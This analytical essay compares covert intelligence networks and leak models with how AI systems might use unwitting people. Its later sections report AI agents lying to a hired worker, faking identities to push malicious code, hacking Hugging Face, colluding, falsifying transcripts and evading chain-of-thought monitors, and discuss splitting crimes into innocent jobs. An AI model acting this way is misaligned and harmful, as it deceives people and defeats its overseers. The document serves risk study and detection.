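*Covert networks* (Oliver, 2014), a review of the field, reports that between 23 and 36 per cent of the possible pairs in these conspiracies communicated. Baker and Faulkner took this as evidence against the common belief that secret networks have few links. But *How a cartel operates* (Ponce and Roldán, 2017) reconstructs a price-fixing cartel among makers of graphite electrodes and finds a decentralized network with few links. It suggests that the network's designers may have cut communication for safety.

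Carlo Morselli and colleagues argued in 2007 that the best structure depends on how a group balances efficiency against security. Drug smugglers must keep making deliveries to earn money, so they need quick communication around a central core. Terrorists can wait longer between actions and be more careful. The argument is plausible, but Oliver points out that the study compared just one network of each type.

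Roy Lindelauf, Peter Borm and Herbert Hamers formally modeled the trade-off between secrecy and information in *The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks* (2008). *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes the two scores these models use. The information score is the number of pairs of members divided by the sum of the shortest distances between each pair, so it equals 1 when every member can talk directly to every other. The secrecy score is the share of the network that stays hidden, on average, after one member is caught. The models rate a network by the product of the two scores, and the best network is the one with the highest product.

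We can score the two invented networks from earlier, one with a single handler for twenty agents and one with five cells and cutouts, again assuming that a prisoner names everyone he can.

| | One handler, twenty agents | Five cells of four, with cutouts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Secrecy, if everyone is equally likely to be caught | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Secrecy, if the risk rises in proportion to contacts | 0.45 | 0.84 |
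| Product, equal risk | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Product, risk by contacts | 0.24 | 0.21 |

If everyone runs equal risks, the single handler is better on both scores. Lindelauf and his colleagues likewise found that, with equal risks, a network around one central person is best when the authorities are likely to detect its communications. When detection is unlikely, the best network connects everyone to everyone. But a handler who meets twenty people is presumably easier to catch than an agent who meets one. When the model allows for this, the handler network loses nearly half its secrecy, the cells lose almost none, and the best designs become cellular. The invented cells still score slightly lower overall than the handler network because their messages travel slowly.

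In a further version of the model, contact between two particular members of the network is especially dangerous, and the best design gives those two as few links as possible to everyone else. Fuchs and Gold were such a pair, but Moscow sent Gold to meet Greenglass the day after he met Fuchs.

The economics paper *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) reaches similar conclusions. It finds that members of a criminal group cooperate more easily when they know more about one another, but each arrest then gives the authorities more information. The best structure can be either a hierarchy or a set of separate cells, depending on how the authorities look for members.

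These models show what a planner should do if he can see and change the whole network. Oliver doubts that members of covert groups usually can, and the cases support this doubt. Jacob Golos's Washington network followed his friendships and Party contacts, and Soviet officers spent years trying to break it up. The models also depend on each link being what it appears to be. For two years, SOE's links to its Dutch agents reliably carried messages that the Germans were writing.

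### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. The physicist David Robert Grimes wanted to test claims such as that NASA faked the moon landings. For a group of constant size, his formula is

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here L is the probability that the secret leaks within t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is the chance that each of them leaks it in a given year. The chance that nobody leaks it in a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a yearly rate of leaks, multiplies it by t, and uses the exponential to find the chance of at least one leak in t years.

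To estimate p, he took three secrets that had come out and assumed each had at least an even chance of leaking by the time it did. Setting L to one half gives p = 1 − (1 − ln 2/t)^(1/N).

The first was PRISM, the NSA surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. With 30,000 people and six years, p is 4.09 in a million. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated. With 6,700 people and 25 years, p is 4.20 in a million. The third was a scandal over unreliable forensic work at the FBI. With 500 people and six years, p is 245 in a million. These figures follow from his assumptions. He used the lowest figure, about four in a million, to be as generous as possible to the conspirators.

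At that value, a secret known to 5,000 people has about a 40 per cent chance of leaking within 25 years, while one known to 50 people has about a 0.5 per cent chance. To keep the risk below 5 per cent over that period, no more than about 500 people could know the secret.

The estimates depend heavily on how many people are counted as knowing. For PRISM, Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff, although he accepted that far fewer people probably knew. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, thinks the true number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 300, p would be a hundred times higher, and the formula would give 50 people the same 40 per cent risk of a leak that it gives 5,000. With the FBI figure instead, the risk for those 50 people would be 26 per cent.

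Robbins also noticed that some of Grimes's curves showed the chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, even though a secret that has come out can't become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula for groups of changing size with one that adds up the risk over time. The error did not affect the formula for groups of constant size.

The formula is also weak for very large groups. The yearly chance of a leak cannot exceed 1, so the formula never allows more than one expected leak a year, however many people know. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used the same p but counted in weeks. He found that a secret shared by the staff of 14 drug companies would have a 95 per cent chance of coming out within 45 weeks. The yearly formula gives about three years for the same people. For groups of a few hundred,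 the choice of unit makes almost no difference.

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that a leak is often not enough to expose a secret. He points out that the AT&T technician Mark Klein and the NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney had disclosed parts of the NSA's surveillance, with little effect, before Snowden came forward with documents. Peter Buxtun tried several times before he succeeded in exposing the Tuskegee study. Hagen thinks Grimes should have dated that study from 1932 instead of 1947, when penicillin was available but the men were not given it. Counting 40 years instead of 25 lowers the estimate of p from that case from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million.

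Hagen argues that people should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence, but his point about leaks also holds for operations we know were real. In 1977, Frutiger told the Swiss police who owned Crypto AG, 43 years before journalists could prove it. Huub Lauwers left out his security check in March 1942, but SOE kept sending agents for more than a year. In such cases the formula underestimates how long secrecy can last, because it treats the first leak as the end of the operation.

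It is too optimistic in other ways. Grimes counts only deliberate or accidental leaks by people who know the secret, not discovery by outsiders. An unwitting person adds nothing to N, so a principal who replaced every witting helper with an unwitting one would seem to become safer without taking on any new risk. But the German codebreakers who read Stöbe's address, the airport cameras in Kuala Lumpur and the tapped phones in Hyderabad did not depend on a knowing insider talking.

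The National Student Association case shows how far off the formula's result can be. Even if 500 people had known about the CIA's money throughout the 15 years, the formula would give only a 3 per cent chance of a leak. One exposure cannot disprove a probability, but the formula doesn't account for the pressure on Sherburne from a colleague who wanted an explanation, or for the public tax files in which reporters could check the story.

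### Operations that nobody exposed

All eight cases came to light, so they cannot show how often such deceptions succeed. Hagen makes the same objection to Grimes's three scandals, since nobody can count the secrets people are still keeping. Grimes accepts that his sample may make his estimated leak rate, p, too high, but thinks his generous assumptions more than compensate.

Studying only exposed operations can make secrets seem much shorter-lived than they are. Suppose that 1,000 secret operations each have a 2 per cent chance of exposure every year, roughly the rate Grimes's value gives for a secret known to 5,000 people. After 25 years, about 400 of them will have been exposed, at an average age of 11 years. A historian who could study only those 400 would conclude that such secrets last about 11 years, when the true average is about 50.

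Selection also distorts the picture of how ignorance broke. Trials preserve phone records and confessions, so exposures that ended in court are easier to study than those in which an agent stopped answering. *In the Shadow of Silence* (2025), a paper on missing data about covert networks, adds that the record depends on observers as well as secrecy, because observers choose what to collect, censor and interpret. Prosecutors trying to prove a conspiracy, for example, look for links between defendants and have less reason to record everyone who received a strange request and ignored it.

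Some successes are on record because the principal wanted to boast. Masterman published his account of the Double Cross System, and Yuri Drozdov told the story of agent D-104. These accounts correct the bias towards failure but introduce another, because retired spymasters choose which operations to describe.

Internal documents are probably the best check, but few become public. The KGB's 1988 survey of North Africa covers its recruiters' failures as well as K's operation, which the Americans could not connect to the Soviets.

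## What AI systems have done with people who did not know

The principal in all eight historical cases was a human organization. The evidence about AI systems in that role is much thinner and consists mainly of a thought experiment, a test from 2023, a study of an online marketplace and an incident at a British government institute.

### A person fooled by a cover story

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gave an early version of the idea in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted by August 2006 and published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). To the objection that an AI, however fast it thinks, can act only as fast as the human hands it directs, he replied that it would use those hands only until it had built something faster.

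In Yudkowsky's example, the AI designs proteins and orders them by email from commercial laboratories. It then finds at least one person who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story" into mixing the contents of the vials. The result is a primitive machine that builds better machines, and from then on the AI doesn't need people. He imagined this taking about a week.

He described the scenario as only something he was thinking of, and warned that each added detail makes a story less likely but more convincing to readers. The scenario also doesn't depend on ignorance, since the AI could pay someone. He did not say what the background story would be or how it would hold up if the person mixing the vials asked a question. But the story would have to convince only one person, once, as Siti Aisyah and Doan Thi Huong said theirs had convinced them.

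### The TaskRabbit test

In 2023 ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, was studying whether AI models could gather resources and copy themselves without human help. Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around CAPTCHA* (2023) summarizes a famous test from that work, on what was then OpenAI's newest model. GPT-4 hired a worker to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the CAPTCHA answer.

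ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much the researchers helped the model. They told it that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that it wanted an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. Its task was to hire a human to open the account. The researchers also gave it a login for TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, a fake name, Mary Brown, and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no working browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it. The researcher was fairly forgiving when its commands were unclear.

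The model wrote the job description itself, offering $20 and accurately stating the task. The worker soon opened the account, but the model encountered another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It planned to delegate this one to another copy of itself. A researcher replaced that step with a reminder that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and the model went back to ask the worker.

The worker solved one puzzle, and the site produced a second. The worker then asked, with a laughing emoji, whether "Mary" was a robot. Nobody had told the model to lie, but it reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, so it wrote the line about its eyesight. The worker solved the second puzzle too, but the puzzle had expired by the time the model submitted the answer, and the researcher ended the test. Boing Boing's version doesn't mention that the attempt failed.

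So the model made up the lie itself, though it did not come up with the plan to hire someone. The lie was suitable because it explained why a customer would pay a stranger to look at pictures. We can't tell whether the worker believed it, since someone who was being paid and did not much care who Mary was might have sent the same answer. The conversation took about an hour, so it doesn't show how long the story would have stayed believable.

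ARC Evals left this test out of its first public report, which used a stricter method. In that report, agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could complete only the easiest of 12 tasks. When researchers asked one agent to trick a particular student into giving up a password, it looked up someone else with the same name and then got stuck on a web page, clicking the wrong button. Researchers supervised every step, and the student was a volunteer. These results are from 2023 models and are weak evidence about later ones.

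### Jobs posted on RentAHuman

In the TaskRabbit test, researchers had to operate the website for the model. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, was designed to let AI agents hire people directly. Within two weeks, it claimed 539,000 registered workers.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 job listings publicly visible on 20 February. The site's identifiers showed how each listing was posted. People, or software controlling a browser, posted 204 through the ordinary web pages. The other 99 came through channels that let programs post directly; 52 used an access key issued by the site, and 47 used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside tools.

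A programmatic channel does not prove that an autonomous AI was hiring. A person can write a short program that posts jobs, or tell an AI system exactly what to post. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge this but argue that other signs point to automation. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. Some listings asked for results to be sent to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, which a worker could not use but a program running there might. These signs are good evidence of software, but a human fraudster using a script would leave the same ones.

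The two researchers separately judged whether each listing was a security concern, then sorted the worrying ones into six kinds of abuse.

| Kind of abuse | Listings | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account fraud | 8 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | Taking another software engineer's place in job interviews |
| Reconnaissance and checking facts | 12 | Telephoning a library to confirm its opening hours |
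| Social media manipulation | 5 | Following an account for $1, with places for 500 workers |
| Getting around login checks | 1 | Help with one-time passwords |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through the poster's link |

The study's counts of abusive listings do not match. The six kinds add up to 35 listings, two of which belong to two kinds, but a later test of screening rules counts 51. The true share of abusive listings could therefore be anywhere from about one in nine to one in six.

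The researchers also report an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.86 for their first judgement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But they disagreed on 24 listings, or 7.9 per cent. Two people answering yes or no at random would disagree at most about half the time, so the score cannot be higher than about 1 − 0.079/0.50, or 0.84. Because so few listings were abusive, chance disagreement would be lower, and the score was probably between 0.6 and 0.7. That is still reasonable agreement, but it leaves more doubt about individual listings.

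Some of the listings also look fairly innocent, such as a request to meet someone at a door in Barcelona with a cold soft drink, which the researchers counted as a security concern. A listing that asked a worker to find and approach a named person in San Francisco is more worrying. Some of the listings for the clearest frauds, such as the bulk email accounts and the job interviews, were posted through the ordinary web pages, probably by people.

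Workers could not check whether a person or a machine was hiring them. Each listing had a field for the type of poster, which was set to "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from programmatic channels. The remaining three were set to "other" (two) and "founder" (one). The "human" label looks more like a careless default than a lie by any AI system. Workers had some reason to suspect a machine, because they knew they had joined a site built for AI agents, and some posters used names such as "Claude" or "OmegaAI Bot".

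The purpose was even harder to see, because a listing gave only the immediate task. Someone who telephones a library about its opening hours may be helping to correct a map or to test whether people will make such calls. The worker is in the same position as the port clerk copying one column of figures, except that no intelligence officer has to decide to leave out the purpose, because short job listings rarely include one.

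Few people may have done this work. Workers had filled at most 295 of the 12,049 places offered in the 303 listings. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid. The study is better evidence that anyone can advertise such jobs cheaply than that a hidden employer can get them done. It also covers only two weeks, and more than half the listings date from the first few days, when many users were probably experimenting.

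### False identities in a British test

The strongest evidence that an AI system will deceive strangers without being told to comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an exercise in which AI agents had to break into a simulated computer network. AISI gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure what the models could do.

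Between 25 and 28 July, some of the agents began acting against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, created several false identities, and used those identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

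The maintainer refused the code. The false identities could make the request look more popular, but the maintainer could still read the code itself. The TaskRabbit worker had nothing similar to inspect, since a CAPTCHA looks the same whoever wants it solved. The agent also messaged people directly, and a member of the public who was suspicious of one of its files opened it in a secure, isolated system. AISI found no resulting harm but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

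AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its security staff saw data leaving through an anonymity network, and stopped the runs within about an hour. The activity had gone on for up to three days because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

In all, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would happen elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs were not independent, because that agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and used its accounts.

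The agents were also trying to complete the exercise AISI had set, and had no evident purpose of their own. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude it could not succeed within the rules. AISI does not think the mistake fully explains the behavior, because agents also went outside the intended task when the instructions were correct. Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to do so.

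It is unclear whether the agent understood that the maintainer was a real person. It was working on a simulated network and may have treated everything it found as part of the simulation. AISI calls its evidence on this mixed and plans an outside review by METR. What the agent understood matters for judging its intentions, but the maintainer would have been deceived either way.

### When the AI is the one kept ignorant

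People have also used false employers and divided tasks on AI systems. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a group it called GTG-1002, which had used Claude to help break into other organizations' computers. The group told Claude it was working for a legitimate cybersecurity company. They also split the attack into small technical jobs, so that no single request showed the attack's purpose.

This combined false-flag recruitment with compartmentalization. Whether or not a model can be said to "know" anything, Claude was in much the same position as Earl Pitts, who gave FBI documents to men he thought were Russians. Claude's only information about who the operators were came from the operators themselves, and each task looked like ordinary security testing.

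The case complicates any claim that an AI is using people for its own ends. If a worker on RentAHuman photographs a building for an AI agent, the agent may be pursuing its own goal, or it may be an unwitting cutout for a person who lied to it about the reason. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a third possibility, in which an outsider makes the agent post the job by hiding instructions in something it reads. They found no example of this, but nobody could tell these situations apart from the listing alone.

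### The network that nobody has demonstrated

None of these cases shows an AI system running a sustained network of unwitting people for its own ends. In the TaskRabbit test, one person helped for an hour with a plan the researchers had supplied. On RentAHuman, few of the programmatic listings led to work, and nobody knows how many came from an AI acting without a person directing it. AISI's agent came closest, since it chose to deceive people and kept trying over several days, but it was doing an assigned task and did not persuade the maintainer.

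Running such a network would mean finding people, paying them, answering their doubts and replacing those who dropped out, while keeping their separate stories consistent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews research on AI agents up to the end of August 2026. It finds stronger evidence for the wider range of tools agents can now act through than for their ability to reliably finish a job, recover from mistakes or have their results independently checked. The review is selective and covers agents in general, so it cannot rule out that some system could manage a network. It also warns that one successful demonstration is weak evidence of how often a system would succeed, a caution that applies to the single lie on TaskRabbit as well as to laboratory results.

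Such a network might already exist without anyone recognizing it. Each worker could describe an odd job and an account name, but RentAHuman's records would probably list the employer as human.

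## Where intelligence practice fits an AI principal and where it does not

We have no real AI-run network to study, so the historical cases are the nearest evidence we have. They could mislead us in either direction, because an AI system lacks some of the weaknesses that ruined human operations but also lacks things that states could rely on, such as a country of its own.

### Why history may understate the danger

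Several operations failed because someone who knew the secret talked, as Elizabeth Bentley and Michał Goleniewski did. An AI principal might have no officers who could defect or confide in a colleague. If no people knew the secret, David Robert Grimes's formula for leaks would give a zero chance of a leak, however long the operation lasted.

But the formula leaves out discovery by outsiders, which would threaten an AI principal as much as a state. Without a defector, though, the Portland ring might have lasted years longer. AI agents can also give away secrets themselves, as an agent called Cass did in an experiment by the British mathematician Hannah Fry, described in Human Resources Director's *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (2026).

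An AI system can also hold many conversations at once. If Sasha, the Telegram recruiter, was telling the truth about his pay and workload, each answer he wrote cost his employers between $3 and $5. Software could answer far more people for far less, although it would have to keep hundreds of cover stories consistent for months.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that AI agents can already commit physical crimes by hiring people through ordinary labour platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork. The agent would divide its goal into small jobs. In Krook's example of a bank robbery, one worker might rent a van, another might drive it somewhere, and a third might teach someone to pick locks. Each job looks innocent, and a worker who does only one may have no way of knowing about the robbery.

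The legal term for such a worker is "innocent agent", meaning someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime. Krook cites an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife.

With an AI system at the top, there may be nobody like Saunders to convict. Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make him a lot of money and later finds that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme, using hired people to register the company and organize meetings. The user did not intend this, the developer did not foresee it, and the law does not treat software as a person. The workers are liable only if they knew about the crime or deliberately avoided finding out.

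Krook proposes closing this "responsibility gap" by holding users and workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent. This could be harsh on workers because, depending on how courts defined those risks, they might convict someone like the man who posted car parts from Cologne as a favour, whom the German judges acquitted.

Krook shows that a criminal plan could be made up of innocent-looking jobs, but not that people would do those jobs as the plan required. He says that in heist films the original plan almost always fails and the mastermind has to come up with another. Unwitting workers would add to this difficulty, as Amer Khayat did when he took his luggage back to the car.

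People may soon find it normal to get odd jobs from software. Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, a Bulgarian summary of a CNBC report, describes companies whose AI assistants pass difficult tasks to paid people. One of them, Duckbill, lets developers connect their own software to its workers and divides each task into smaller ones. These businesses are legitimate, but their workers will get used to small, unexplained jobs.

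### How persuasive an AI recruiter might be

An AI system might also be more persuasive than a human recruiter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. The study first appeared in June 2026, and the researchers have since added a follow-up.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those from a chat on a neutral topic.

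| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

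In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI system increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

People were also bad at noticing falsehoods, which would help anyone with a cover story. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

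But persuading someone to change an opinion or give away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than persuading them to run a strange errand for an unknown employer. The participants had signed up for a paid study and risked nothing by agreeing. They were also talking to strangers, whereas Ethel Gee met her supposed American commander through a man she loved. Hackenburg and his colleagues accept that AI may not be more persuasive than someone people already know and trust.

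The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on giving was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Fading would hardly matter for a same-day task such as posting a parcel, but a cover story like Crypto AG's has to last for years. An AI employer could keep talking to its workers, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would preserve the effect.

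### What a service has that an AI system lacks

The four North Koreans who left Kuala Lumpur flew home to a government that would protect them. An AI system runs on machines that somebody owns, and the owner can keep records of what it does and switch it off. If it copied itself to another machine, that machine would also have an owner. But that owner may not notice, and anyone can run a freely downloadable model without its developer seeing what it does.

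Intelligence officers can also meet people and watch how they behave. The KGB took two or three years to find a suitable recruiter in North Africa, and the North Koreans saw both women rehearse. An AI system has to judge a candidate from messages and pictures. It could pay someone to meet the candidate, but that person would be a cutout whom the police could find and question.

An intelligence service also has more secure funding than an AI system. When Iran demanded $1 million to release Hans Bühler, the BND could pay. An AI system needs an account that a bank or platform can freeze, and in Krook's scenario a user has to provide a card or login before the system can start hiring people. Cryptocurrency would avoid the bank, but the AI system would still have to obtain some.

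Intelligence services can also rescue their agents or punish them. K, the consulate technician in the KGB's survey, kept quiet because he feared the local authorities. An AI system could threaten a worker in writing, but that might frighten the worker into going to the police.

An AI principal's inability to rescue the people it uses probably matters less. Russian services still find recruits, even though the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, warned people who do jobs for Russia in October 2025 that they were disposable, might not get paid and would not feature in any prisoner exchange (Hull & Humber Chamber, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, 2025).

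| | Intelligence service | AI system acting for itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who knows the purpose | Officers, who may defect or confide in someone | Perhaps no human, though AI agents may disclose it |
| Conversations | As many as its staff can manage | Many at once |
| Recruitment | Officers, personal contacts and adverts | Job platforms and adverts |
| Safe base | Its own country | Machines that others own |
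| Vetting | Meetings, observation and tests | Messages, pictures and hired go-betweens |
| Money | A state budget | Accounts that others can freeze |
| Hold over agents | Pay, loyalty, rescue, blackmail and arrest | Pay, persuasion and written threats |
| Records | Largely its own, which it can burn | Copies held by developers, platforms and payment firms |

Many of these disadvantages disappear if a state uses an AI system as a handler. The state would still have its territory and money, and could talk to far more people. But its officers would know about the operation, so one of them could defect.

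### Reading the messages afterwards

An incident in July 2026 shows how much evidence AI agents can leave on other people's machines. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine the break-in.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 joined the attack. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They could see who had given tasks to whom and what the agents wrote about why they took part. Nobody can examine SOE's Dutch operation this closely, because MI6 burned the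 telegrams.

The agents' separation failed because they all used the same internal software service, much as Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass shared a courier. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in a comment in an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

But the investigators arrived on 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that some of the activity leading up to the attack took place in May. OpenAI had records that might have helped it anticipate the attack, just as the Germans had the message with Stöbe's address long before they could read it.

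The agents had studied how to alter their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

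Eight days after METR's report, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers look for signs of trouble in a model's "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a task. Astra has more control over this text and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

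OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions, and it now monitors all outside use where the model operates tools. But The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as "deeply worried" by the trend, because monitoring this reasoning "has no good substitute now".

To hire someone, an AI system has to send messages and arrange payment, which leaves traces even if its reasoning reveals nothing. The lack of evidence from its reasoning matters most when each job is innocent in itself. If the system hires someone to rent a van for a robbery, an investigator couldn't tell that from the rental request alone and would need the reasoning or all the other requests.

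### Checking reports from a distance

An AI principal would depend on what its workers sent back, as SOE depended on its captured radios. It might do better than SOE in some ways, because it could compare a photograph with maps in seconds and track each worker's record over time. SOE's staff failed to track the missing security checks in this way.

AI systems can still get simple physical facts wrong. Vesti.bg describes a customer of the assistant company Dazzle who wanted a broken window repaired and a glass table top bought. The AI system mixed up the two types of glass and began considering whether the table top would fit the window. A human worker quickly spotted the mistake.

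An AI principal could hire a second person to check on the first. If one worker in ten sends a false report and the workers are independent, both reports will be false only once in a hundred times. But if the police have taken over the first worker's account, they may control the second worker's account too, and can make the reports agree, as the Twenty Committee did. The second worker is also one more person who can describe the job to the police.

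Investigators could probably deceive an AI principal for a while with only a cooperative worker's account and some plausible pictures. Abwehr officers defended their agents partly to protect their own prestige. An AI system may lack this motive, but it would still need a way to check the pictures.

### Whether style and timing link the compartments

One model writing to hundreds of people might be recognizable by its style. In the persuasion study, the AI systems answered in less than a second and wrote 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds and wrote 54.

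The researchers also tested AI systems held to roughly the debaters' length and speed. These were no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and people rated them as more human-like than the unrestricted systems. An AI recruiter that slowed down to pass for a person would lose its advantage but could still be as persuasive as an elite debater. The timing was easy to control, but the models did not keep to the requested length, so the researchers had to adjust the instructions every day.

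A shared style is weak evidence that two listings come from the same principal, though, because one model may have written both for unrelated customers. Leo Marks grew suspicious of the Dutch radio messages because they contained no coding mistakes, but so many people now have AI write their job adverts and emails that faultless text proves little.

Shared practical details are much better evidence. If two supposedly unconnected jobs use the same payment account or delivery address, investigators can follow it from one worker to the next, as the FBI followed Harry Gold from Fuchs to Greenglass.

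Copies of one model may also share weaknesses. If one worker asks a question that the cover story doesn't account for, the same question may cause trouble in other conversations. Human handlers would be more likely to improvise different answers. This is a guess based on how such models work, and nobody seems to have tested it on a network of hired people.

### Which part of the history fits best

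Russia's online recruitment is a better model for an AI principal than most Cold War operations. Its recruiters find strangers through adverts, never meet them, pay them small sums and ask for a video as proof. An AI system could do all of this, but it could not easily copy Safo's skiing holiday with the Austrian adviser or the East German theatre director's courtship.

But most of the known sabotage recruits realized they were breaking the law, so their cases are weak evidence about people who think a job is innocent. The parcels from Cologne are a closer comparison. Russian recruiters also have a state behind them, and the failure of one network does not put their headquarters at risk. Crypto AG is the better comparison for a longer deception of skilled workers, and its owners needed witting people inside the company to manage the engineers.

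In a speech that the House of Lords Library dates to 16 October 2025, McCallum mentioned both hired recruits and autonomous AI. He said MI5 needed to study "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might escape human control. The Independent (2025) reported that British spies had begun work on the problem.

McCallum discussed the two subjects in separate parts of the speech, however, and did not say that an AI system had recruited anyone or was about to. He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm. This is evidence that MI5 takes the possibility seriously, but it does not show that MI5 has seen a case. The House of Lords Library calls the likelihood of losing control of AI uncertain.

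### What platforms, employers and investigators could look for

A worker usually sees only one job, so the best place to look for a hidden plan is where several jobs can be seen together. A platform can compare listings that share an account or payment method, and a payment company can do the same across platforms. A developer that also runs the model may be able to see the whole plan.

Platforms could ask whether software is posting a job, who is responsible and what the job is for. They would have to check some of the answers, since workers could learn almost nothing from the poster labels on RentAHuman. They could also hold unusual jobs for review and give workers an easy way to report them.

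Mint's *Your wish is an AI agent's command* reports that 65 per cent of more than 20,000 websites tested by the security firm DataDome, which has a commercial interest in the subject, had systems for detecting or blocking AI agents. But detecting that a visitor is software does not show whether it is a shopping assistant or a hidden employer.

False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose 100 listings out of a million belong to hidden schemes, and a screening program catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. It would flag about 10,000 innocent listings along with 90 bad ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged listings would belong to a scheme. Platforms would need a quick second check, such as asking the poster to explain the job, before accusing anyone.

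Reports from workers could help more as a network grows. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a strange request, the chance that at least one person reports it is about 10 per cent with ten people and 95 per cent with 300. Someone must also act on the report, and the Swiss police did not act effectively when Peter Frutiger told them who owned Crypto AG.

Employers could ask staff to mention outside requests for routine information, especially paid ones, and assure them that they won't get into trouble for doing so. An unwitting employee has no reason to hide such a request, so asking may work better than surveillance. McCallum said MI5's protective security branch had published advice on job adverts that look too good to be true.

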